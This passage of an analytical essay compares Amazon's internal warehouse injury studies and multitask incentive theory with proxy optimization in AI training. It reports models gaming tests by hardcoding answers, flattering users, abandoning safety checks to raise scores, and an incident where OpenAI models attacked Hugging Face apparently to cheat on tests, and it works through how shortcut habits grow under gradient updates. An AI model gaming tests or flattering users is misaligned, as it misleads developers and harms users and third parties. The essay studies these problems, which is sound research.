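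λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality that the score counts, and
(1 − λ)w for a quality that it omits.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the system's behavior is driven by the score rather than by the principal's own objective, which the system has partly absorbed. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the system's behavior with and without evaluation.

The paper's main proposition is that omitted qualities receive less effort than they would in the best possible allocation, and that total value is lower as a result. The proof relies on the ratio of effective weight to true weight, which is 1 − λ for every omitted quality and higher for every counted one. Suppose an omitted quality received more effort than is ideal. Because of diminishing returns, the last unit of effort there would be less productive than in the ideal allocation. The system would allocate effort this way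 only if effort elsewhere had become less productive too, so every other quality would also be getting more than its ideal share. The total would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

The same ratio predicts which measured qualities will get too much effort and which too little. Human raters often can't tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one, so a reward model built on their ratings may give pleasantness more weight than the developer would. In that case, Wang and Huang's result predicts that an AI trained with that reward model will flatter users.

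### Speed and care in numbers

Suppose the true objective is the sum of speed and care. Each equals twice the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 100 units of effort. An even split gives 2√50, or about 14.1, for each, and the highest possible total, about 28.3.

If the score counts only speed, with all the weights equal to 1 and λ equal to 0.8, the agent's effective weight on speed is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and its weight on care is 0.2. If s is the effort on speed and c the effort on care, one more unit of effort adds 1/√s to the agent's weighted sum when spent on speed and 0.2/√c when spent on care. The agent divides its effort so that these gains are equal, which happens when c is 4 percent of s, so about 96 units go to speed and 4 to care. Speed rises by 39 percent to 19.6, which a manager who looked only at that figure would see as a large improvement, but care falls by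 72 percent to 3.9, and the total falls by 17 percent to 23.5.

The size of the loss depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Effort on speed | Effort on care | Change in speed (%) | Change in care (%) | Change in total value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 55.2 | 44.8 | +5 | −5 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | +26 | −37 | −5 |
| 0.8 | 96.2 | 3.8 | +39 | −72 | −17 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | +41 | −100 | −29 |

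When λ is 0.1, Wang and Huang's proposition holds, but the agent loses only about a seven-hundredth of the value. The loss is small because, near the ideal split between care and speed, the gain from more speed almost offsets the loss from less care. "Inevitable" distortion can therefore be too small to matter, and the practical question is how strongly the score drives behavior.

The proposition also depends on an assumption beyond the four basic ones, that the effective weights leave some qualities with no effect on the score. Wang and Huang present the result as true of any evaluation with fewer dimensions than quality itself. But suppose the grader reports one number, the sum of speed and care. The evaluation has one dimension and quality has two, yet an agent that maximizes this number splits its effort evenly. Wang and Huang reply in advance that a single overall score can steer behavior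 in only one direction, but one direction is enough if it is the right one. Developers seldom have such a score, so the conclusion will usually hold, but only because their scores leave out some qualities.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without limit as developers give AI systems more tools, such as web search or a code interpreter. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools add at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools add at least 210. Testing budgets rarely grow that fast, so the share of these dimensions that developers test shrinks toward zero.

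Their next step, that distortion must keep getting worse, is weaker. It depends on the loss always rising as coverage falls, which the main proposition doesn't establish and the worked example contradicts. With the same weights, the loss is 17 percent if the score counts one of two equally valuable qualities and 25 percent if it counts one of six. If it counts one of a hundred, the loss is only 7 percent, because a score that covers almost nothing draws little effort away from everything else.

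### When the loss has no floor

Care can't fall below zero in this example, so even an agent that responds only to the score destroys at most 29 percent of the value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when the loss has no such limit. In the paper's model, a robot changes a world whose attributes all matter to a human, but the robot's proxy measure includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs among the attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value.

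They first show that if the robot's optimization settles anywhere, it settles where every omitted attribute is at its floor, though they note that this floor may be harmless. Their main theorem guarantees a disaster under two conditions. The first is a mathematical property called compactness, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Given compactness, for any level of value, however terrible, there is a floor low enough that fully optimizing the proxy leads to an outcome below that level. Without compactness, the theorem no longer guarantees this.

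A small example shows what each condition does. Let speed and health both start at 0, and let each unit of speed cost a unit of health. Suppose value is −e^(−speed) − e^(−health), so that each further gain matters less and each further loss matters more. Value starts at −2, falls to −3.1 when speed is 1 and health is −1, and reaches −148 when they are 5 and −5. If health can't fall below −1, value falls no further than −3.1. If value is instead twice the speed plus the health, the first condition fails, and raising speed keeps increasing value without limit.

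The proof starts with all the states of the world that are at least as good as some chosen level. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. If an omitted attribute can still fall, the robot can take resources from it and beat that score. A robot that keeps raising its score must therefore reach a state worse than the chosen level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends online content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but the proxy counts only two of these. In their calculations, optimizing any two eventually leaves total value lower than at the start, although the first steps may help. They also show that the designer can still gain by revising the proxy as the situation changes, or if the system leaves the omitted attributes unchanged.

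The second condition matters most for the comparison with warehouses. A worker's health can decline very far. For an AI system, how bad the outcome can get depends on what the system can affect. A coding model in a sealed test environment can at worst produce a worthless program, but one with access to a company's live database can delete it.

Small errors in a proxy can also have large effects when choices unfold over time, which the worked example does not cover. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that receives a reward of M each time it reaches its goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can return. The proxy mistakenly gives an additional M/20 for every step the system spends at a stepping stone on the way. If a round trip takes 100 steps, pursuing the goal yields an average of M/100 per step, while waiting at the stepping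 stone yields five times as much. The system therefore stays at the stepping stone permanently and never reaches the goal. The reassuring result in the table's second row holds for a single division of effort, but not for every task that takes many steps.

### Which assumptions the two settings share

The multitask model describes a person who earns a wage, dislikes risk and is willing to do only a limited amount of work. Several of these features are unnecessary for the central result.

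**A fixed budget of effort.** A shift has a fixed number of minutes, but a worker's total effort can vary because they can work more or less hard in each minute. Holmstrom and Milgrom don't need to assume a fixed total, because the rising cost of effort is enough to make tasks compete. Wang and Huang do assume a fixed total. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) uses a related model in which the budget is the computation that a designer lets a language model use on an answer. A larger budget lets the designer obtain outputs with more of each quality, but it doesn't add to the proportions in which those qualities can be combined.

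In the worked example, too, an agent with 200 units of effort still divides them in the ratio 96 to 4 and still falls 17 percent short of the best possible result. But it achieves more than an agent that divides 100 units ideally. The agent matches the original ideal total of 28.3 once it has about 144 units, although care doesn't regain its original level until the agent has 1,300. Distortion in Wang and Huang's sense is a shortfall from the ideal, so AI systems can be distorted and still improve every year, even in qualities that nobody scores. Warehouse workers have no comparable source of extra effort.

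The argument relies more heavily on the assumption that tasks compete for effort. If practice at passing tests also makes a model's code better in ways the tests don't check, then rewarding the score improves those unmeasured qualities too. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken the distortion, but maintain that some remains as long as the links are imperfect. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if the two tasks are complements, a stronger reward for the measured one increases effort on the unmeasured one. Speed and ladder use are plainly substitutes, but whether passing tests and writing readable code are substitutes is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one kind of task to another.

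Lifting tires a stower, but a language model may not have anything like fatigue. In the median example, the update favored the program with stored answers and the honest programs equally, so it didn't push the model away from honest work. Training would do so if the honest route were less likely to succeed, or if the developer deducted points for length or computation. Thaman found that all 13 models took more shortcuts when the honest route grew longer. This looks like avoidance of effort, but a longer route also gives a model more chances to fail, which could also explain the result.

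*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gives a clearer example. In a game for two language models, each can check for a hidden hazard that threatens the other and then warn it. An automatic method rewrote the instructions for one model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise its overall score, which each check lowered. The pair's success rate rose from 22 to 100 percent, while the share of cases in which the model checked fell from 51 percent to 0.3 percent. The new instructions exploited the fact that the most attractive option in the game was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant changed this pattern in two different ways, success fell to 12.5 percent in one version and to zero in the other. The model does not get tired, but it almost stopped checking because each check lowered its score and earned no separate credit.

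**Risk aversion.** A worker who dislikes risk suffers when a faulty scanner or a run of heavy items lowers her rate, and in the standard theory this is the main reason to keep incentives weak. Holmstrom and Milgrom state that risk aversion isn't essential to their analysis. Setting r, the measure of risk aversion, to zero removes the denominator of their formula but leaves the subtraction for the unmeasured task. Common training methods reward a model according to its average score, with no penalty for variation, so r is in effect zero. The case for weaker rewards in AI must therefore depend on distortion alone.

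The fixed part of the wage, β, divides the gains between employer and worker but doesn't affect how the worker allocates effort. Its exact counterpart in AI training is a fixed amount added to every score. Adding 10 points, for example, would change nothing because the software compares each attempt with the average of its group.

The variable part differs more between Amazon and AI training. Amazon relies mainly on the threat of discipline, so the multitask model predicts that workers who are close to the cutoff, or fear they are, will neglect uncounted work the most. In training, the pressure stops only when all the attempts in a group get the same score, such as when all eight programs pass.

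**The option to leave.** In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent accepts the job only if the wage compensates for the effort and the risk. The principal has a reason to care about any burden the job puts on the agent, because the principal pays for it through β. In a warehouse, this works only to the extent that workers know the danger and have other jobs to go to. AI training has no equivalent of the option to leave, and the harm from neglected qualities usually falls on users, who may not notice it for some time. The prediction about where effort goes still holds without this option, but the claim that the resulting contract is the best one for both parties together no longer does.

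**Behaving "as if" maximizing.** Wang and Huang treat a language model as if it maximizes something, without claiming that it literally does. They follow the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that a theory should be judged by its predictions. They propose a test from economics, which checks whether a set of choices is free of certain contradictions, such as choosing apples when pears were just as affordable and later paying extra for pears over apples. If the choices pass, some stable objective could have produced them, regardless of how the chooser actually made them.

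*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and passed this test almost perfectly, more consistently than human subjects. It also reviews work in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices much less consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats stable preferences as something to test in each model, because the architecture doesn't guarantee them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), nobody has yet run the consistency tests on models trained with some of the newer alignment methods.

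Consistency alone would not show that a model maximizes its score. Malenfant tested this more directly by telling models exactly what they would gain or lose by paying to protect a partner. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should pay only when its share of the team's reward exceeds 0.35 plus the price of the information. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol switched between not paying and paying within 0.013 of the predicted share. Fable 5 understood the payoffs perfectly but paid in 98 percent of the cases where doing so would lose it points, and it sometimes said it was putting the partner's safety first. Claude Opus 4.8 switched close to the predicted share but paid in 46 percent of the cases where doing so would lose it points.

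These payoffs were described in the models' instructions, and responding to a described incentive isn't the same as being trained on a score. Still, the results make it hard to assume that any language model will behave as a score maximizer. But the direction of the distortion doesn't depend on whether these models have goals, because training makes well-scored behavior more likely and doesn't reinforce qualities that don't affect the score. Without the maximizing assumption, we can't predict precise figures such as the 96-to-4 split.

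### How much quality factory workers gave up

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) measured the effect among 126 workers in five Chinese factories that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers recorded how much each worker produced but checked at most 5 percent of the goods and didn't trace defects to individuals. In one round, the researchers offered a bonus for output above a target, which came to roughly 40 percent of base pay. In another, the same workers received only an encouraging letter. Inspectors secretly examined everything the workers made.

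The bonus raised hourly output by 16 percent and the defect rate by 72 percent compared with the letter alone. Almost all of both increases came from workers on a fixed hourly wage, whose output rose by 29 percent and whose defect rate nearly doubled. Among workers already on piece rates, output rose by less than 4 percent and the change in defects was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues reported the same contrast in the version they published in 2018.

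Earlier studies had mostly found weak trade-offs or none. Hong and colleagues think this is because the employers in those studies could usually see the quality of the work, even when they didn't pay for it. One of their examples is a study of windshield installers on piece rates, who had to redo faulty work at their own expense. Two of the researchers had also previously studied a bonus in one of the five factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. The size of the distortion seems to depend on how hard the unrewarded quality is to observe. The factories did not necessarily lose money from the 72 percent rise in defects, since defects may have been rare to begin with. The researchers did not study profits.

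The piece-rate workers' results have two possible explanations. The workers may never have sacrificed much quality for speed, or they may have done so when they first started on piece rates, long before the experiment, and had little quality left to give up. Hong and colleagues' theory supports the second explanation. If it is right, a study of people who have worked under a piece rate for years could find almost no difference between slightly higher and slightly lower pressure, even if the piece rate itself had lowered quality considerably.

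## Injuries and speed in Amazon's own studies

When the pandemic began in early 2020, Amazon stopped monitoring warehouse workers' rates, paused write-ups for slow work and let employees take unlimited unpaid time off. This created a rough comparison period with less pressure to work fast, which doesn't exist for workers who have been on a piece rate for years. Injury rates in the warehouses fell 40 percent below their 2019 levels, and Amazon set up a research project to find out why.

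Injuries are the most serious thing a scan count leaves out. The project's documents provide evidence on whether speed causes injuries, and on whether Amazon overlooked this omission or knowingly accepted it.

### Project Soteria

Senate HELP Committee staff learned of the research from an Amazon employee's testimony in a Washington State safety case. They asked for the exhibits by name, and Amazon gave them eight internal documents about this and related studies, but no emails or messages.

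Project Soteria began in 2020, and its team called it the first comprehensive causal analysis of injuries at Amazon. The team used more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. They tested 42 variables that might explain the decline, including the weight workers lifted, customer demand, staffing, write-ups and earlier injuries. Injury rates correlated most strongly with demand at the site, the number of items a worker processed per hour and the total weight the worker lifted.

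In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed, and more than doubled after a second or final one. The team suggested that stress and fear of dismissal were the reason. They also concluded that the pause in write-ups had helped reduce injuries.

For an average full-time employee, every 15 extra hours of "flexible time" (vacation and other paid or unpaid leave) also lowered the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 percent. Fewer hours at work can't explain much of this, since 15 hours is little more than 1 percent of what a full-time employee works in 28 weeks. The team thought workers used the time to recover when they felt sore. But the figure covers only reported injuries, and a worker with a sore back and plenty of leave may stay home for two days and never report it.

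Amazon seems to have been considering cutting unpaid time off from 40 hours to 26, which the team warned would raise reported injuries by 25 percent. At a rate of 15 percent per 15 hours, losing 14 hours should raise them by only about 16 percent, so the team may have expected each hour to matter more when workers have few left.

### How far the pandemic confuses the picture

The figures on write-ups are weaker evidence than they look. A worker whose shoulder already hurts might slow down, get a write-up for slowness and report the injury a week later. The data would show the write-up before the injury, even though the write-up did not cause the injury.

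The pause in discipline avoids this problem, because Amazon applied it to everyone regardless of health. But its effect is hard to isolate because of the timing. Amazon stopped monitoring rates and began offering unlimited unpaid leave in early March 2020, then stopped write-ups two weeks later, while the pandemic was changing how people worked and what customers ordered. Amazon ended the unlimited leave on May 1 but kept the pause on write-ups until October, so a statistical model might be able to separate the two policies' effects. Outsiders cannot check how well Soteria's model did this, because Amazon has not released the data. Austin Nichols, a researcher on another Amazon team, testified in 2023 that Soteria might not have controlled for confounding factors, and he rejected its conclusion that the pause had reduced injuries.

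The annual figures are consistent with Soteria's account but don't prove it. Sanders put the decline for all of 2020 at nearly 27 percent in the letter that opened his investigation, which is reprinted in the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C*. The Strategic Organizing Center, a group backed by labor unions, used the injury records that Amazon files with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for its report *Failure to Deliver* (2025). It calculated that injuries per 100 full-time workers across Amazon's US operations rose from 6.6 in 2020 to 7.9 in 2021, after discipline had resumed. The end of almost any other pandemic measure could also have caused that rise.

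### What Amazon's leaders turned down

Soteria's team first recommended that Amazon keep its pause on disciplining workers for working too slowly while the team's research continued, and test more generous time off at a few sites. Leadership rejected both ideas. According to the team's August 2020 report, leaders wanted "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery. After discipline resumed, however, Amazon wrote up a smaller share of its slowest workers for a time.

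The team then took on a different problem, which was how fast people could work without more of them getting hurt:

maximize the rate, subject to injury risk ≤ a chosen threshold.

The solution for pickers in robotic warehouses was 341 items an hour, 21 percent more than the existing 282. Keeping the risk constant at that speed would have required seven other changes. Amazon would have had to increase unpaid time off by more than 600 percent and raise headcount by 26 percent to staff the sites fully. It would also have had to issue far more write-ups, even though the same report linked write-ups to injuries.

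This problem includes injuries in its constraint, so they are no longer an omitted variable. But when changes such as extra leave and staff make it safer to pick 282 items an hour, the solution raises the rate until the risk is back where it started. The Committee saw no evidence that Amazon adopted the higher rate or the changes that went with it.

A later trial suggests that speed and safety don't always conflict. Between April and June 2021, pickers at a Washington warehouse spent at least a quarter of each shift in a different job. Their musculoskeletal disorders (strains and sprains from repeated or awkward movement) fell by half. Their average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but was above 300 by the end. The team asked leadership to help offset the temporary loss. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, but it gave the Committee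 no evidence that this came from the trial. The trial is weak evidence because it covered one building for three months, and the pickers might have become faster anyway.

Soteria's team also proposed slowing the robots. In a robotic warehouse, robots carry tall containers of goods to each worker, often one right after another. A gap of 10 to 15 seconds between containers would have given workers short rests throughout the day. Amazon asked a second internal team to review the analysis behind the proposal, and dropped the planned trial on that team's advice.

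### Project Elderwand's limit on repetitions

A separate study, Project Elderwand, began around 2021 and examined the lower backs of pickers in robotic warehouses. Its team set an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, which is about 216 an hour after subtracting two half-hour breaks. The average picker was making 2,398 picks, or 266 an hour, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000 a day. The pickers in robotic warehouses who spoke to the Committee all had expected rates above the limit.

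The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 percent. It would reduce the average picker's workload by the same percentage (458 picks out of 2,398), so the team may have assumed that risk is proportional to the number of picks. But according to the same document, injury risk increases by 0.7 to 0.9 percent for every 100 additional picks, which implies that 458 fewer picks would reduce risk by only 3 or 4 percent. The two estimates may refer to different kinds of injury. The documents support the claim that more picks mean more risk, but the size of the limit's benefit is very uncertain.

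To enforce the limit, the team wanted to adapt software that already prompted workers to stretch or breathe deeply for 30 seconds every hour. The new version would stop assigning items to anyone working too fast. They proposed a preliminary trial to check whether this would disrupt operations, and acknowledged that the trial would be too small to measure any effect on injuries.

Amazon told the Committee that this trial had shown the tool didn't work effectively, and ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports that the company called the intervention "ineffective" in a public post. Amazon's witness in the Washington case said the software sampled the work in a way that couldn't enforce the limit. But if so, the trial couldn't show whether the limit would protect workers' backs. Amazon could also have lowered the expected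 rate, which requires no new software. It says it chose other ways to reduce the physical risk of picking.

### The "frailty" report

In 2022 Heather MacDougall, then Amazon's vice president for workplace health and safety, asked Core AI, a team of economists, engineers and scientists, to audit Soteria. The team found no statistically significant causal effect of speed on injuries. In its data, faster workers had fewer injuries, and people who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers had more "frailty", meaning a higher intrinsic likelihood of injury.

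Faster workers can have fewer injuries than slower ones even if speed harms everyone. Suppose that each year stronger workers have 3 injuries per 100 people at 250 items an hour and 4 at 300, while weaker workers have 6 at 100 items an hour and 8 at 150. If the stronger workers work at 250 and the weaker ones at 100, the faster group has half the injury rate, but both groups would have more injuries if they sped up. Comparing different workers therefore doesn't show how slowing down would affect the same worker.

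Core AI acknowledged much of this. They could not follow a worker over time, so some of their slow workers might have slowed down because they were already hurt. The Committee interviewed one such worker, who picked 212 items an hour before a shoulder injury and could manage only 55 afterward. Core AI also had no data on the rates workers were told to meet, and accepted that a high target might make people rush and get injured. Their analysis therefore can't rule out that the pressure to meet a rate causes injuries.

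According to The Star's *Amazon disregarded internal warnings on injuries, US Senate investigation claims* (2024), Amazon described the two reports as an example of how it has several teams study safety. Asking a second team to check a causal claim is sensible, but the audit came two years after leaders had turned down Soteria's first recommendations, so it can't have been the reason for those refusals in 2020. It also evaluated only the proposal to slow the robots.

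A third internal team compared injury and productivity figures from January 2017 to April 2022. They found a strong correlation in one type of robotic warehouse but little or none in several other types of building. An Amazon witness called their analysis unreliable because it left out factors such as how long workers had been in the job.

All of this became public through a report by one party's staff, who interpreted each refusal in the least favorable way. Amazon called the report's information selective and outdated. The partisanship matters most when the Committee says, as it does repeatedly, that it saw no evidence that Amazon had adopted a recommendation. Amazon may have made changes that its eight documents don't mention, though it had good reason to tell the Committee about them.

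### The Washington State case

Washington's labor department cited Amazon four times in 2021 and 2022, over warehouses in DuPont and Kent and a delivery station in Sumner. According to The Columbian's *Amazon forced drivers to work at dangerously fast pace, WA regulator says*, the department argued that the pace at Sumner left too little time for proper lifting and made it "impractical for workers to follow Amazon's safety training". The stower who skips the ladder also has too little time to follow safety training.

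Amazon appealed, and in July 2024 Judge Stephen Pfeifer threw out all four citations after a yearlong hearing. Before the ruling was public, Claims Journal (2024) reported Amazon's account that he found the state had too little evidence that the pace was hazardous. *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024), a summary by the trade association Washington Retail, adds that he saw no substantial link between high injury rates and specific jobs. The state's appeals board upheld the decision that October. The department then planned to go to superior court, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024).

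The ruling deserves weight because the internal studies were exhibits in the case and Pfeifer heard Amazon's witnesses answer questions about them. But he had to decide whether the state had proved violations at three sites, while Soteria's team asked whether speed and discipline raised the average risk of injury across hundreds of thousands of workers. Speed could raise that average even if the state could not prove a hazard in any particular job.

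### Robots and minor injuries

A study from outside Amazon, published in *ILR Review* in April 2025, offers indirect evidence by comparing the company's robotic warehouses with its traditional ones. Severe injuries were 40 percent lower in the robotic ones, but minor injuries linked to repetitive movement were 77 percent higher, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), a Chinese news report. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots but Expert Claims They Could* (2026) gives the same figure for minor injuries. The researchers also read workers' posts on Reddit, which described robotic warehouses as physically easier but more mentally draining because of the repetition and the faster pace.

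Robots take over much of the walking and heavy carrying, but they also keep a worker in one place, making the same movement at a speed the machine helps to set. Because these changes happen together, the study can't isolate the effect of pace. Its results are consistent with pace and repetition causing strains while machines prevent some of the worst accidents.

### Is Amazon more dangerous than other warehouses?

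How high Amazon's injury rate looks depends heavily on which warehouses it is compared with. In 2023 Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.5 injuries per 100 full-time workers, according to the Strategic Organizing Center. That was 20 percent above the federal average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees (5.4), 35 percent above the average for all warehouses (4.8), and 76 percent above the average for warehouses run by other companies (3.7).

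Amazon prefers to be compared with large warehouses. Comparing buildings of similar size is reasonable, but Amazon employed 79 percent of the people who worked in warehouses that large in 2024, so it is mostly being compared with itself. An Amazon representative told The Nation (2024) that the industry average was inaccurate because competitors report their injuries under different industry codes.

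The Strategic Organizing Center's best-known claim is that serious injuries are almost twice as common at Amazon's warehouses as at others, at 5.9 per 100 workers against 3.0 in 2024. "Serious" here means that the worker needed time off or had to move to lighter duties. Light duty accounts for 4.9 of Amazon's 5.9, and time off for only 1.0, which is lower than the rate at other warehouses. Amazon may give light work to people whom other employers would send home, so its injuries may be no worse than theirs. That wouldn't explain why its total injury rate is higher, at 6.2 per 100 workers against 3.7.

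Injuries also rise during big sales. Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of its Prime Day sale in July 2024, about a third more than in the week before. More people work longer hours in such weeks, so the higher count alone doesn't show that faster work is more dangerous. Injury rates were also highest in peak weeks, according to internal documents that the Committee published in an interim report, but the figures don't separate the effect of speed from that of fatigue after long shifts.

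In 2025, the latest full year available, Amazon reported that its recordable injury rate in US warehousing, which counts injuries needing more than first aid, fell 16 percent from the previous year and 39 percent over six years. The rate of injuries that led to time off was flat on the year. A 16 percent fall from the 2024 recordable rate of 6.2 gives about 5.2, compared with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 rate of 4.5 for all warehousing and storage, Amazon included. Injury rates have also been falling elsewhere. Private employers across all industries reported the fewest injuries and illnesses in more than 20 years, according to Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026).

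The measured improvement also depends on the starting year. Amazon measures its progress from 2019, before the pandemic decline. The Strategic Organizing Center measures from 2020, the last full year before Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025, and finds only a 10 percent improvement by 2024. Halving the 2020 rate would have meant 3.3 injuries per 100 workers across Amazon's US operations. The 2024 rate was 6.0, and the declines Amazon reported for 2025 would bring it to about 5.

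All these comparisons assume that employers record injuries in the same way, which the Committee doubts in Amazon's case. They also measure the overall danger of the work, so Amazon's results could improve through better equipment even if its speed requirements still caused injuries. The evidence that speed contributes to injuries is fairly good, because it comes from several kinds of data and fits what is known about repeated strain, but the size of the contribution is unclear.

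### Overlooked or accepted

A measure that omits a variable can do harm in two ways. It may be misspecified, meaning that pursuing it fails the party who set it. Or the harm may be what economists call an externality, which falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it, while that party may be getting exactly what it wants.

Suppose an injury costs 100 in total. Amazon bears 30 of this in compensation and lost work, and the worker bears 70 in pain and lost earnings. Working slowly enough to prevent the injury would cost Amazon some output:

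| Cost to Amazon of slowing down | Amazon's gain from slowing down | Worker's gain | What keeps the rate high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10 | +70 | Managers look only at scans and miss the company's own loss |
| 50 | −20 | +70 | The rate serves Amazon, and the worker bears most of the harm |

In the first row, the measure is misspecified, and a researcher who shows managers the injury data helps the company. In the second row, Amazon has no financial reason to slow down, even after seeing the same data. It would slow down only if it gave its workers' injuries more weight than the 30 it pays for them, or if someone made it pay more. Federal fines add little to what it pays. The Committee counted more than 50 violations over two years for which OSHA proposed penalties totaling less than $300,000.

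Amazon may have overlooked the effect of speed before 2020, since it had never comprehensively analyzed the causes of its injuries. After that, its leaders had an internal study that linked speed and discipline to injuries, and they rejected its main recommendations because of the effect on productivity and delivery. This looks much more like an externality than an oversight. The main doubt is about the leaders' reason, which comes from the researchers' account of the decision. No record of the leaders' own discussion is public.

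Amazon says, however, that safety is its top priority. If that were literally true, the rate would be badly misspecified, and the leaders should have welcomed a way to correct it. By its own count, Amazon has spent more than $2.5 billion on safety since 2019, so "indifferent" doesn't describe it well either. Its choices suggest that it wants fewer injuries and will pay for equipment and training to prevent them, but is reluctant to give up speed.

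The job rotation trial is a possible exception. If rotation halved strains and left pickers faster than before, dropping it would have harmed Amazon as well as its workers. A manager who answers for this month's rate has a reason to avoid a temporary fall from 300 to 260, even if the company would gain later. In that case, the measure used to judge managers would be misspecified.

The worker on the floor faces the same problem in either case, because the rate doesn't account for harm to her back and the multitask model predicts that this harm will be neglected. The cases differ in what the people who set the rate will do once they know about the harm.

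### The same distinction in AI

Some reward hacking plainly comes from a misspecified reward. OpenAI gained nothing from a reward model that favored goblins, and a developer whose model hardcodes the answers to five tests gets a function that doesn't work. In both cases, the developer wants to find and fix the flaw.

For other systems, whether the proxy fails the owner depends on what the owner wants. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designer of a content recommender cares about the community's well-being, so a proxy that omits it fails the designer. A company that cared only about advertising revenue could be satisfied with the same recommender and proxy, even as its users were harmed. Similarly, a model that flatters users fails a developer that wants it to give accurate advice, but may not fail one that mainly wants users to come back. Inspecting the training software would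 not distinguish these cases.

A single incident can also harm both the developer and another company. When OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests, OpenAI could no longer trust the test results and Hugging Face had to deal with the attack. OpenAI has a reason to prevent such attacks because it wants reliable scores, but that reason doesn't get stronger as the damage to the victim increases.

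The closest AI parallel to Amazon's decision in 2020 is a developer's choice to forgo a remedy when it knows both the remedy and its drawback. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but somewhat reduced honest performance. A developer that has read this and still leaves the tests visible is accepting some cheating in return for a better score. It will have to deal with the bugs if it uses the resulting code itself, but if it sells the model, most of the bugs will affect its customers, and the developer will suffer only if they notice and complain or leave.

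The injury record is fairly good evidence that pressure on a measure can harm something the measure omits. It is weak evidence that such pressure defeats the aims of whoever applies it, because Amazon largely got the speed it wanted. For AI, the record is therefore a better guide to how companies may respond to known flaws that harm others than to how often training will surprise a developer.

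## Workers respond to incentives, models are changed by training

A stower comes to work wanting pay, rest and a healthy back. In the standard economic account, a quota changes the consequences of what she does, but not what she wants. Two minutes of rest now bring her closer to a written warning, so she rests less. If her manager announced at noon that nobody would check rates for the rest of the day, she could slow down at once, because she would no longer have a reason to hurry.

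A score in AI training differs from a workplace metric because training uses it to change the model's parameters. If the developer later deletes the tests that produced the score, the parameters stay the same, and the model keeps writing the kind of program that used to pass.

The third step of the argument from analogy assumes that what happened in warehouses did not depend on the workers being people. That is harder to believe if quotas and gradient updates change behavior by different means. But the difference is less sharp in practice, because training can produce models that respond to incentives, and a quota can change what workers want.

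### One update in numbers

Suppose a model faces a coding task that has a shortcut, such as copying stored answers. It takes the shortcut with probability p = 0.05. The shortcut always scores 1, and honest attempts score 0.3 on average, so the model's average score is

J = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.7p.

Training doesn't set p directly. It adjusts parameters, and the simplest one to use here is the log-odds of the shortcut, θ = ln(p / (1 − p)). A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. The average score therefore rises with θ at the rate

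dJ/dθ = 0.7 × p × (1 − p) = 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.033.

A gradient update changes θ in proportion to this slope. With a step size of 1, the first update raises the log-odds from −2.944 to −2.911, which raises the probability of the shortcut from 5 to 5.16 percent.

Averaging over single attempts gives the same figure. The average score is 0.335. One attempt in 20 uses the shortcut and scores 0.665 above that average, which raises θ by 0.95 × 0.665. The other 19 score 0.035 below it on average, which makes honest work slightly less likely and raises θ by an average of 0.05 × 0.035 per attempt. Weighted by frequency, the two contributions are 0.0316 and 0.0017, which add up to 0.033.

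The habit grows faster as it becomes more common, because a model that takes the shortcut more often gives the next update more examples to reinforce. The probability of taking the shortcut needs about 17 updates to rise from 5 to 10 percent, 10 more to reach 20 percent, and only 7 more to reach 40. It passes 50 percent after about 36 updates in all, and 95 percent after about 71. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of growth "rich-get-richer" and says that what a model ends up learning depends on which strategies it happens to explore first.

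If the shortcut's probability starts at 0.1 percent, it takes about 1,450 updates to pass 50 percent. If it starts at zero, the slope is 0.7 × 0 × 1 = 0, and the probability stays at zero no matter how well the shortcut would have scored.

### Shortcuts that a model never tries

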